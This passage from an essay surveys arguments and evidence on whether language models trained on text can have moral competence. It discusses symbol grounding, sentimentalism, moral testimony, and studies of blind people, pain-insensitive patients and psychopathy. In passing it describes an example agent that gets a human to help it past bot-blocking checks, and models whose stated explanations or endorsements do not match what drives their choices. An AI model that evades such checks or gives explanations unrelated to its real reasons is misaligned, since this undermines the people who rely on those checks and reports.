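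A model's stated reasons can mislead even when they fit its choice. Kasat and colleagues cite 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues showing that models' step-by-step explanations can leave out what determined the answer. Suppose a model chooses "(B)" because it tends to favor that label, then writes a paragraph about the value of human life. The paragraph may be excellent moral reasoning that fully supports "(B)", but swapping the labels would reveal that this reasoning didn't produce the choice. Changing the scenario and checking whether the verdict changes appropriately therefore gives better evidence of competence than any explanation alone.

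### The limits of written tests

None of these tests isolates what a model learned from ordinary text, because the researchers mostly tested finished assistants, and several of the models had also learned from images.

Other limits come from the tests being in written form. A care home resident might tell a nurse that she feels fine but flinch when her son comes into the room. A tester who turns this scene into a scenario must either mention the flinch, in which case somebody has already noticed it for the model, or leave it out, in which case no reader could know about it. The test can show how the model interprets a flinch that the text describes, but not whether a system in the room would have noticed it. Putting the sentence among fifty others makes the task harder, but somebody still had to observe each detail and put it into words.

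This doesn't matter for some jobs. A system that sorts a company's email works with text that already exists, and a test made from real email could include everything the system would receive. It matters much more for a robot in the care home or an assistant that follows a video call. The EgoNormia benchmark uses first-person video to test models on norms in physical settings, and Zhu and Lazar report that models do far worse on it than people.

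A written test also can't establish whether a model cares about the resident. The model might write that someone should speak to her alone, which would be good advice whether or not the model was worried about her, and further questions would only produce more text of the same kind.

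## Arguments about whether text is enough

A critic who doubts that a language model understands betrayal or pain can't settle the matter by questioning the model, because its answers are only more text. Critics usually argue instead from what any learner could learn from text. Some of these arguments are about meaning in general, and others are specifically about morality.

Arguments that text is not enough can be sorted by what a model would lack if the argument succeeded: correct verdicts, an understanding of why those verdicts are correct, or the motivation to act on them. Someone who asks "It has never felt pain, so how could it know that torture is wrong?" doubts the model's verdicts because it lacks a feeling, and needs a further premise to connect the two.

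### The dictionary problem

Suppose you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a dictionary whose definitions are all in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words you don't know, and eventually back to words you have already looked up. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to introduce the symbol grounding problem. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, concludes that people must learn the meanings of some words without definitions, almost certainly by using their senses and movements to pick out what the words stand for.

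Only some words need to be learned from experience. A tiny dictionary might define "cruel" as "causing pain on purpose", "pain" as "what you feel when something hurts", and "hurt" as "cause pain". A reader who knows neither "pain" nor "hurt" can't learn them from these definitions, because each depends on the other. But someone who has burned a finger and learned to call the feeling "pain" can work out "hurt" and "cruel". *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a person must already know before they can learn the rest from definitions.

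Harnad argues that a system that only manipulates symbols can connect them only to other symbols, and that symbols need a connection to something else to have any meaning of their own. If both premises are true, any meaning we find in the system's output is, in Harnad's words, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

Harnad was criticizing older AI programs that followed explicit rules, and he hoped neural networks would link their symbols to sensory input. A text-only language model is a neural network without that input, so the same problem applies to it. But its training text is much richer than a dictionary, because it records which words people use together and in what circumstances. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) cites several studies in which language models represented colors or places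 in roughly the arrangement they have in the world.

The arrangement of words in a text can't by itself determine what the words refer to. A community could speak a language just like English except that "pain" and "pleasure", along with all related words, had swapped meanings. Its texts would have the same pattern as ours with the labels switched, and a reader couldn't tell from the pattern alone which word described the feeling of a burned finger. The difference would lie in what people were reacting to when they wrote.

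If the dictionary argument works, it casts doubt on whether a system trained only on text can understand moral words. Such a system could still give correct verdicts, because it could use the word "wrong" correctly and human readers would supply the meaning.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. For example, a speaker who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window opened, and understanding the expression means recovering that intent. They argue that no amount of text could teach a system this relation, because text contains the expressions but not the intents.

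In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes good at predicting how one castaway, B, replies to the other, A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are, so Bender and Koller expect it to fail.

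The story supports two separate claims, that the octopus will eventually be found out and that its messages would mean nothing to it even if it weren't. The first is a prediction, and later evidence has weakened it. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", but by 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore retell the story with castaways who might never notice the switch. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many replies, because people keep having new things to communicate, but a learner that generalizes doesn't need to memorize them all.

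Suppose A asks whether to kill and eat a goat that has been keeping her company. The octopus has never seen a goat, but it could give sensible advice if B had written enough about hunger and companionship. The second claim would still hold, because the octopus couldn't pick out the goat it had advised her about. So the part of the argument that has held up is about understanding.

Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They allow that a dataset might teach some aspects of meaning if it includes labels for how pieces of text are related, such as that one sentence follows from another. By that standard, Delphi's labeled judgments and people's comparisons of a chat assistant's answers might count as more than text alone.

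Bender and Koller consider a similar exception for computer code. A model that had processed every Java program on GitHub, but never the programs' inputs and outputs, could not learn what running a program does. Colleagues replied that the code on GitHub includes tests that list inputs with the expected outputs. They accept this but think that developers would have to equip the model to recognize the tests. Writing about people's lives contains something comparable, since it often describes an act along with the reaction of somebody it affected, though a critic can fairly answer that the reaction is also only text.

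Bender and Koller also cite studies of children. Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and babies learn the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from recordings. Bender and Koller conclude that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form alone. But television provides plenty of sights and sounds. These children lacked someone to interact with, so the studies are better evidence that interaction matters than that the senses do.

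### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out the grounding argument in three lines:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers notes that the first premise may be false if text input counts as a kind of sense, but mainly attacks the second, that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. A single possible exception would refute this premise, so Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images.

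The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something close to a thinker without senses: a man created floating in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart. Avicenna held that the man would be aware of his own existence. The man still has the capacity to see and touch, so Chalmers prefers the example of an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. We can conceive of such a system without any obvious contradiction. Chalmers takes this as a reason to believe the system is possible, unless something defeats the inference, such as a discovery that all concepts are partly sensory. Research on human concepts suggests that some are partly sensory and some aren't, and the concept of two is unlikely to be.

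Arguments from what we can conceive are never very secure, and Chalmers calls this one far from conclusive. He doesn't claim that predicting text produces a thinker, and the argument can't show that it does. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that a lack of senses rules out thought altogether.

Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully possess concepts such as "red, painful, and loud", or bodily ones such as dancing. Language would help a lot. A being that exchanged text with people could think about Barack Obama, because the name reaches it through a chain of speakers that begins with him. It could also use the word "red" knowledgeably, but only with the partial understanding of someone who relies on what others say about colors.

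These limits affect some moral concepts more than others. "Equal", "promise" and "owe" seem to be mostly about relations between people, so a being without senses might grasp them about as well as we do. Chalmers himself lists "painful" among the exceptions. "Cruel" probably falls in between, since it involves both suffering and the intention behind it.

In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), slides for an earlier debate, Chalmers distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. He suggests that current language models may do the first but not the second, and that the rest of the dispute is partly verbal. This seems hasty in the case of morality, because the difference between moral performance and moral competence is neither verbal nor a matter of experience.

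### How a model's states could be about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that people use "grounding" for at least five things:

- **Referential:** a connection between a representation and the thing it stands for.
- **Sensorimotor:** a connection to representations from the senses and from movement.
- **Relational:** connections to other words.
- **Communicative:** the common ground that speakers establish in a conversation.
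- **Epistemic:** a connection to a store of information, such as a database.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" (Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that only referential grounding solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem, because the other four kinds of grounding it identifies connect one representation to another. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding, but a system's internal image of a dog is also a representation, and we still have to explain what makes it an image of a dog.

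To show this, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth. Researchers fit it to millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect the word "dog" to barking, fur and the pull of a leash. But it would have learned from recordings of people's contact with the world, just as a language model learns from their writing. They accept that the recordings would carry much more information than writing, which makes the difference one of degree. A skeptic could conclude that neither system is grounded, so the example mainly shows that sensory data don't solve the problem by themselves.

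Their positive account borrows from philosophical theories of how a brain state can be about something. Most of these theories require that the state carry information about a thing, usually because the thing causes it, and that it have acquired the function of doing so through evolution or learning. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be in error because that isn't its function. Natural selection gave certain nerve cells in the visual system the function of detecting edges, so they are in error when they respond and no edge is there.

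Language models plausibly have the first ingredient, a causal connection to the world. Stoves burn people, who write about it, and training on their writing changes a model's weights. The second ingredient, the function of tracking the world, is less certain. Prediction training keeps a state because it helps predict words, so the state's function might be only to track words. Coelho Mollo and Millière put particular weight on reinforcement learning from human feedback as a source of the second ingredient. If raters mark down bad advice about stoves, for example, training will favor states that carry accurate information about stoves.

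Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately leave open whether referential grounding, the connection between a model's words and the things they refer to, is evidence of understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't. It is only a first step, but a necessary one, because a verdict has to be about an act before it can be correct or mistaken about that act.

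It is also less clear how the account applies to "wrong" than to "stove". Raters reward the moral answers they approve of. A state shaped by this training might have the function of tracking what is wrong, or only what raters disapprove of, and these differ whenever the raters are mistaken. The same difficulty arises for a child whose parents teach right and wrong by praise and scolding, though the child can later argue with them.

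### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend a position between those of Harnad and Chalmers. They define an intelligent agent as one that has motivation, can predict signals, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that language models have shown prediction is possible without grounding, but that the other three properties require it. An agent can't prefer one state to another unless something outside its symbols gives those states a value, and it learns about causes by acting and finding out what changes. But they argue that none of this has to happen in physical space, so a program that acts on the internet, where its actions have consistent results, could have all four properties.

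Their example is an agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It writes software, sells it, keeps track of which methods pay best and asks a human helper to get it past checks meant to block bots.

The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan leave out feeling and consciousness as features of human intelligence in particular, and accept that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent. That definition is reasonable, but it means their argument has little bearing on moral competence. Their agent could meet the whole definition while making its money by fraud. They also concede that physical intuition may require a body. An agent doesn't need physical intuition to earn money online, but it could need it for a moral judgment that depends on whether a toddler can reach a pan.

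If intelligence requires acting and finding out what happens, pretraining on text isn't enough, because a model that only predicts text does neither. The model wouldn't need cameras or limbs, though, since a company could let it act and see the results by giving it tools.

### Feeling as part of moral judgment

The arguments so far would apply equally to a model that discussed cooking. Sentimentalism is a view about morality in particular. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we find an act vicious by feeling disapproval of it, and that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Jesse Prinz, a contemporary philosopher, holds that judging an act wrong involves a disposition to feel emotions such as anger or guilt about it. Applied to language models, the argument runs:

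1. To judge that an act is wrong is, at least in part, to feel or be disposed to feel a certain way about it.
2. A model that has learned only from text has no feelings.
3. So it makes no moral judgments, whatever its output.

The sentimentalist conclusion is about what a moral verdict is. A model could still reproduce verdicts that began as other people's anger, because the people who wrote the training text had feelings and recorded many of them. A sentimentalist should expect trouble mainly in cases nobody has written about. When a company first offers to imitate a dead parent's voice, for example, people may feel uneasy before anyone has written about it, and a model would have to predict that unease from older cases.

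Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, answers Rodogno's argument that nobody can fully use the concept "morally wrong" without mastering when certain emotions are appropriate. Rodogno compares a person without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that identifies colors by their light frequencies. The blind person could name colors correctly but would miss the connections between colors and moods. Semler replies that a blind person can learn that blue tends to calm people, and even work out why red suggests anger. Semler also argues that someone can miss a few such connections and still have the concept.

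Rationalists reject the first premise. Kant held that we can tell a lying promise is wrong by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them, so the lie depends on others being honest. No step in this reasoning requires a feeling. Sentimentalists reply that we can't work out what to care about by checking principles for consistency. Someone could consistently follow the principle of never helping a stranger, and it is hard to explain what is wrong with that without mentioning that strangers suffer.

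In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie makes a stronger claim about an actual system. Currie argues that GPT-4o lacks emotional concepts, as part of answering whether people can empathize with chatbots. Emotions evaluate a situation as good or bad and push people to act, and Currie finds nothing in GPT-4o that does either. Some of the support is weak. Currie cites GPT-4o's statement that it doesn't act out of love, but companies train their assistants in how to describe themselves. Yu and colleagues also found internal features for physical suffering and emotional distress in a Llama model, which suggests that language models have at least some information about emotions. A sentimentalist can accept this and still maintain that something is missing, because having information about emotions isn't the same as feeling them.

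Feeling matters most clearly for motivation. Seeing someone in pain makes most people want to help, but we can't assume that a model's stated disapproval will affect what it does. In the charter experiment, the models that did not go on to follow the charter endorsed it as much as those that did.

### Knowing what pain is like

The acquaintance argument is narrower, because it requires only that a moral judge has felt something. In a well-known thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Many philosophers think that she learns something when she first sees red. A language model seems to be in Mary's position with respect to pain:

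1. Pain matters morally because of how it feels.
2. Only someone who has felt pain, or something like it, can know how it feels.
3. So a model that has never felt anything can't grasp why pain matters.

Chalmers would largely accept the second premise. The weak point is the step to the conclusion, because "how it feels" can mean two things. In the first premise, the important fact is that pain feels awful. Mary could learn this from other people, who scream, beg for drugs and describe the pain afterwards. She can't learn the particular quality of the feeling from them, but it isn't obvious that she needs to know that quality to know why she shouldn't cause pain.

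Semler supports this with cases in which people go beyond their own experience. We can recognize that making an octopus suffer is wrong without any idea of what its suffering is like. Someone who has been sad may understand very little about depression, and a depressed friend could reasonably resent having the two compared. Semler also cites Dror's point that the fact that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, matters more than what the hurt was like.

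But everyone in these examples has felt something. Semler acknowledges this and discusses Véliz's view that a moral agent needs at least some sense of pleasure and pain, which it can then extend to other cases. No one has ever met a being that understands morality without consciousness, so neither side can cite a clear example. Semler asks defenders of Véliz's view to explain what a small amount of experience adds to the knowledge that pain is bad.

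First-hand experience may add a sense of scale. Suppose a hospital has to choose between a treatment that causes a week of severe nausea and one that permanently removes the sense of smell. A person who has been badly nauseated has one reference point for the comparison. A text-only model has to rely on patients' reports, though many reports may be a better guide than one person's memory. The model has more trouble with babies and animals, who leave no reports, but a person's own experience may also mislead in those cases. The acquaintance argument therefore gives some reason to doubt a model's judgments when they weigh one kind of suffering against another, but little reason to doubt that a model could tell that torture is wrong.

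Véliz also connects experience with motivation, arguing that we are moved by imagining the pleasure or pain an act might cause. Semler replies that a being without experience could still want others to do well, if wanting is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. On that account, researchers can test for motivation by observing what a system does. A model that follows a norm but drops it when somebody rewords the task would not count as strongly motivated.

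### Seeing what a situation calls for

Aristotle thought a good person needs experience more than theory. He observed that young people can be excellent at geometry but not yet wise about how to live, because wisdom is about particular situations. John McDowell developed this idea in the twentieth century, arguing that a kind person reliably notices when someone's feelings call for a response, and that no list of rules could replace that ability. Somebody who applied such a list mechanically, however long it was, would eventually do something that a kind person could see was wrong.

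There are two ways to turn this into an argument against machines. The first is that morality can't be put into rules, computers follow rules, and so computers can't make moral judgments. Semler discusses a version by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser and replies that it is an objection to one way of programming machines. The objection applies well to GenEth, whose driving principle treated steering into a child as no worse than leaving the lane. It applies much less to a language model, which learns from examples, somewhat as Aristotle recommended, instead of being programmed with moral rules. If McDowell is right about rules, that is a reason to prefer learning from many cases.

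The second version is harder to answer. Moral perception involves noticing what matters in a situation, but a text-only model receives a description from someone who has already done some of the noticing. This directly affects whether verdicts are right, because a judge who misses the care home resident's flinch will probably give the wrong advice. Kilov and colleagues' experiment, which mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, gives this argument some support.

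Semler replies that people also learn morally relevant facts in several ways. We see that someone is in pain, or somebody tells us, and it doesn't matter which way we find out. This is right about how people get information, and it suggests that a camera might fix the problem, but a camera only supplies the scene. Aristotle and McDowell are describing a trained ability to pick out what matters in the scene, which a person with perfect eyesight can lack.

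Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, with correction from others, so reading about justice would not be enough. Pretraining on text involves no acts. Training an agent on tasks is closer to what he described, although its value depends on whether the corrections reward good conduct or only the appearance of it.

McDowell also claims that someone who fully sees that a friend needs comfort is moved to give it, so a person who reports the need and does nothing hasn't fully seen it. If he is right, a model that behaves badly must also have defective moral perception. Many philosophers find this implausible even for people, who often see what they should do but fail to do it because they are tired or afraid.

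### Being told what is right

Suppose a friend whose judgment you trust tells you that it was wrong for your manager to read a colleague's diary. You believe it, and you are right. But if you have no idea why it was wrong, you won't know what to think when the manager reads a blog the colleague has published. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that moral testimony can give us knowledge that something is wrong without giving us an understanding of why. An argument against text-only learning follows naturally:

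1. A text-only model learns about right and wrong from what other people have written.
2. Accepting what others say doesn't give anyone moral understanding.
3. So a text-only model has no moral understanding.

This argument doesn't cast doubt on verdicts, since verdicts based on reliable testimony would also be reliable. It doesn't directly concern motivation either, because someone can be strongly motivated to do what a trusted friend says is right.

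The second premise is true only of bare verdicts. Text also contains explanations, objections and thousands of cases that differ in one respect, and people gain a good deal of their moral understanding from reading. The argument is therefore much more convincing against a system trained on short labels than against one trained on ordinary writing. Anthropic found that models behaved better after training on examples with explanations than after training on examples of good behavior alone. This result fits the distinction but doesn't show that the models understood the explanations.

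Hills's own account of understanding makes the question easier to investigate. Semler quotes a list of six abilities, which in the diary case would be:

- following someone else's explanation of why reading the diary was wrong
- giving the explanation in your own words
- concluding that it was wrong from the fact that the diary was private
- drawing the right conclusion about a similar case, such as the public blog
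- giving the right reason when told that reading the diary was wrong
- giving the right reason in a similar case

The six abilities don't include feeling or experience, and a tester could check all of them in writing. Current models can explain clearly why it is wrong to read a diary. The fourth ability is a better test than explanation, because a model can write a good explanation that played no part in its verdict. The models that Oh and Demberg tested would have done badly on it, since just relabeling the options changed many of their answers.

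According to Semler, Sliwa objects that Hills's account confuses moral understanding with the ability to put it into words. On Sliwa's view, moral understanding is knowing right from wrong, and emotional experience gives us a fuller grasp of what makes an act wrong. But Sliwa allows that people can reach this understanding in more than one way, so a being without emotions would lack one way of reaching it.

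### Moral agency without consciousness

Functionalists define a mental state by its role, such as how it responds to information and what it causes, rather than by what it is made of or how it feels. Functionalists about moral agency apply this view to machines, though they disagree about how much to require of a machine before it counts as a moral agent.

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) assumes that language models have no moral agency or understanding and asks only whether they reliably approximate what a good human agent would do. The ten criteria include sensitivity to context, openness to correction and resistance to manipulation. This is a sensible approach for a city deciding whether to put an autonomous bus on the road, Brophy's main example. It doesn't answer the arguments above, because it starts by assuming that the models don't understand. In the terms used here, Brophy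 offers a demanding standard of moral performance, which a system could meet without moral competence.

Semler requires more, but argues that a being could be a moral agent without consciousness. For Semler, a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. This takes four capacities: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding those reasons. Semler examines whether each capacity requires experience.

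The beliefs and desires behind an intentional action need not come with any feeling. You can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without feeling anything in particular. Semler thinks a being has acted for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps for that reason. Responding to reasons also means that it would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. For instance, someone dividing money between two people should change the division on learning that one of them had stolen from the other.

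Semler often returns to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. A zombie that had hurt someone could explain why this was wrong and offer to make up for it, and Semler sees no good reason to deny that it was responsible. Semler admits that the example won't convince critics who tie responsibility to guilt or resentment. These critics doubt that functioning like a moral agent is enough to be one.

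The larger problem is applying the example to language models. A zombie lacks conscious experience but has everything else a human has, including the eyes, body, childhood and lifetime of acting among other people that a text-only model lacks. So even if Semler is right that consciousness isn't necessary, it doesn't follow that text is sufficient. Semler doesn't claim that it is, and says that artificial moral agents still have a long way to go.

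The argument works best against anyone who assumes that a system that feels nothing can't respond to moral reasons. It leaves open whether a particular system does respond to them, which we can only find out by changing the reasons and observing what the system does.

### Which premises evidence can test

Several of the disputed premises are about what people or machines can do, and some are about what words such as "judgment" should mean.

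| Premise | Whether evidence can test it |
|---|---|
| A system that learns only from text will fail at tasks that depend on contact with the world | Yes, by comparing text-only models with models that also see |
| Someone who has never had a sensation will miss inferences that other people draw | Yes, by studying people born without a sense, such as sight |
| Without the usual moral feelings, people judge badly, or judge well and act badly | Yes, by studying people with psychopathy, among others |
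| A text-only model can apply a moral reason to a new case | Yes, by changing the facts and checking the verdict |
| A model's internal state tracks harm and not just disapproval | Partly, by finding cases where the two differ, but we also need a theory of what makes a state about something |
| Judging an act wrong consists partly in feeling disapproval | Only indirectly, since it is mainly a claim about what moral judgment is |
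| Responsibility requires consciousness | No, unless we first agree on what responsibility is |

Studies of people can't test every version of the second and third premises. A person who has never felt pain has still felt hunger, fear and affection, so good moral judgment in that person would show that such judgment doesn't require having felt pain. It wouldn't refute Véliz, who thinks a moral agent needs some kind of feeling.

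Evidence is also unlikely to settle whether judging an act wrong consists partly in feeling disapproval. Psychologists can find out whether people usually feel something when they call an act wrong. But if a machine without feelings gave the same verdicts as a wise person in every case, and acted on them, Prinz could still deny that it had made a moral judgment and a rationalist could still insist that it had, even if they agreed about everything the machine would do.

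## People who lack a sense or a feeling

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could make a person born blind understand color. Such a person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but think "yellow" describes how the petals feel. Psychologists have since tested this claim and similar ones about people who can't feel pain and people who feel little for others.

### Color and the look of animals

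The evidence is mostly against Locke. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes earlier research with Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that physical objects have colors, that thoughts don't, and that people can detect color only with their eyes. Blind adults also know that red is more like orange than like blue.

Kim and colleagues gave animals' names, in Braille or print, to 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants ordered the animals by size and height, then sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, skin texture and color. The groups' average size rankings were nearly identical. Both put elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently put bears above cows. Individual blind participants' size orderings agreed with those of a separate sighted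 group 50% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the sighted participants.

The obvious explanation for what the blind participants knew is that sighted people had told them. If so, they should have known most about the features that are easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues measured ease of description with an index that rises when people describe a feature in few words and use the same words as each other.

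| Feature | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Color | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The blind participants knew least about the feature that is easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants answered that hippos have fur, a sensible guess about a land mammal, while nearly all the sighted ones answered "skin". This kind of inference can be more accurate than looking. Most sighted participants thought that sharks have skin instead of scales, but 55% of the blind ones chose scales, as you would expect for a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

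Another possible explanation for the gap in color is that people seldom mention the colors of familiar animals. Kim and colleagues know of no evidence for this, but reporting bias makes it quite likely. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which smaller language models called bananas green, apparently because people mention a banana's color more often when it is unusual.

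Blind people do better on questions about color when they can reason out the answer. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 blind and 19 sighted people. As Trott recounts in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, the blind participants agreed less about the usual color of an object, but both groups made similar judgments about how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a color. For example, both expected two fire trucks to match more often than two pairs of pants. Some blind participants wrongly thought that polar bears are black, but they had a good reason, which was that black fur would absorb heat in the cold.

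Hauptman and colleagues tested such reasoning by asking 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors various objects have. The objects came in 30 pairs, such as a fairy tale book, where color helps attract children, and an instruction manual, where it isn't needed for that. Both groups estimated more colors for the objects that benefit from them. Blind participants' estimates correlated with those of sighted people at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 between sighted people. One sighted participant justified an estimate by mentioning the colorful books at home, while a blind participant reasoned that colors grab a child's attention.

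People may also know a fact without making much use of it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes earlier research in which most blind participants could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color to sort these foods into groups.

These experiments suggest which moral facts are easiest to learn from language, although none of them was about right and wrong. Someone who has never been to a funeral can work out that laughing might hurt the mourners, but somebody has to tell them whether to wear black or white, because that depends on local custom.

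### Judging pain without having felt it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have nerve fibers that don't carry pain signals normally, so a burn or a broken bone doesn't hurt them. If the acquaintance argument is right, they should have trouble understanding other people's pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) by comparing 12 patients with a larger group of people who could feel pain. Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, describes the three tests:

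- **Written situations**, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite. The patients rated other people's pain much as the comparison group did.
- **Faces of people in pain.** The patients were about as likely as the comparison group to detect pain.
- **Video clips of accidents**, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, without visible or audible signs of pain. The patients gave lower and more variable ratings, and found the clips less upsetting.

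In the clips, the patients had to estimate pain from the event alone, without seeing the injured person's reaction. The written situations didn't include a reaction either, but people talk a lot about dentists and mosquitoes, so the patients could have learned how much these things hurt. Nobody had told them how much it hurts to hit the floor at the speed and angle shown in a clip. A text-only model would probably also be better at estimating pain that people often talk about than pain from a specific event that nobody has described to it.

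The patients also completed a questionnaire about how strongly they share other people's feelings. Their average score was no different from the comparison group's, but their individual scores strongly predicted how much pain they attributed to others. The comparison group showed no such relationship. This may be because most people can draw on their own memories of pain, while someone without such memories has to imagine the other person's pain, and some people are more inclined to do this than others.

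The study had only 12 patients, so the strength of this relationship is uncertain. For example, an observed correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. A 2009 brain-imaging study by Danziger and other colleagues offers some support. The British Psychological Society reports that patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective, and that the comparison group again showed no such link. This evidence is only suggestive because each brain region has many functions.

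These results fit a weak version of the acquaintance argument better than a strong one. A gymnastics coach with this condition could know that it is wrong to let a child train with a serious injury, but might underestimate how serious a fall was if the child got up without crying.

### Psychopathy and two kinds of wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, little empathy or guilt, and persistent antisocial behavior. If moral judgment consists partly in feeling, as sentimentalists hold, people with psychopathy should make moral judgments differently from other people.

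Much of the research uses the distinction between moral and conventional wrongs. Researchers describe an act and ask whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three accept talking in class if the teacher permits it, but not hitting. This makes hitting a moral wrong and talking in class a conventional one.

In 1995, James Blair gave this task to 10 psychopathic patients and 10 other patients in secure British psychiatric hospitals. The psychopathic patients tended not to distinguish between the two kinds of wrong. Surprisingly, they were too strict, treating talking in class as wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair proposed that psychopathic people don't respond normally to a victim's distress, so they never learn what makes hitting different from merely breaking a rule.

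But patients in a secure hospital have a strong reason to seem reformed, and condemning everything is a safe way to do so. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore used a different method. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that society considers half of the acts on a list wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts.

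Suppose there are eight moral and eight conventional wrongs. Under Blair's method, a patient who says all 16 would be wrong even if an authority allowed them classifies eight correctly, whether he is trying to impress the staff or can't tell the difference. Under the new method, he has to choose eight as moral. If he can't tell the difference, he will classify about eight of the wrongs correctly, but if he can, he will classify nearly all of them correctly.

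Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did, so the study doesn't rule out every deficit. Still, it is much larger than Blair's and removes the most obvious reason for giving misleading answers. It is good evidence that many psychopathic offenders know which acts other people consider morally wrong.

However, the new method also changed the question, so a prisoner could answer correctly by reporting society's view without sharing it. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American crowdworkers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits are associated with differences in both kinds of judgment. The participants were ordinary crowdworkers, so the results may not apply to offenders.

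Other differences appear when a verdict depends heavily on the victim's feelings. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 other offenders. The groups judged intentional and attempted harms similarly, but the psychopathic offenders were more lenient about accidental harms. This would make sense if they give less weight to suffering, since an accident involves no bad intention to condemn. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits in the general population also affected judgments about causing fear in others. It argues that standard dilemmas miss such effects because they test abstract principles.

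Young and colleagues describe it as puzzling that people with psychopathy seem to combine normal moral knowledge with immoral behavior. The usual checklist for psychopathy counts antisocial behavior toward the score, so people with high scores will tend to behave badly whatever the cause. The link between high scores and bad behavior therefore doesn't show that the missing feelings cause the behavior.

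### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries avoid this circularity because doctors identify them from scans and medical records. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, helps connect emotions with decisions. Damage to it can change how someone behaves while leaving intelligence and language largely intact.

The best-known adult case is a man called EVR in the medical literature. He was a successful accountant until a brain tumor and the surgery to remove it damaged this region when he was 35. He then had trouble running his own life, went bankrupt and divorced twice. Yet when Saver and Damasio tested him in 1991, he could still suggest sensible solutions to social problems and predict their consequences, and he reasoned about Kohlberg's moral dilemmas at a mature stage.

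Adult patients' verdicts are not entirely normal either. In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues reported that six people with damage to this region judged most situations as other people did. But the patients were more willing to approve of a distressing act that would save more lives, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group in hiding.

Damage in early childhood seems to do more harm. In 1999, Anderson and colleagues described two adults in their early twenties, one injured at 15 months and the other at three months. Both had grown up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally. They stole, lied and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they were also at a very early stage of moral reasoning, and thought about dilemmas mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

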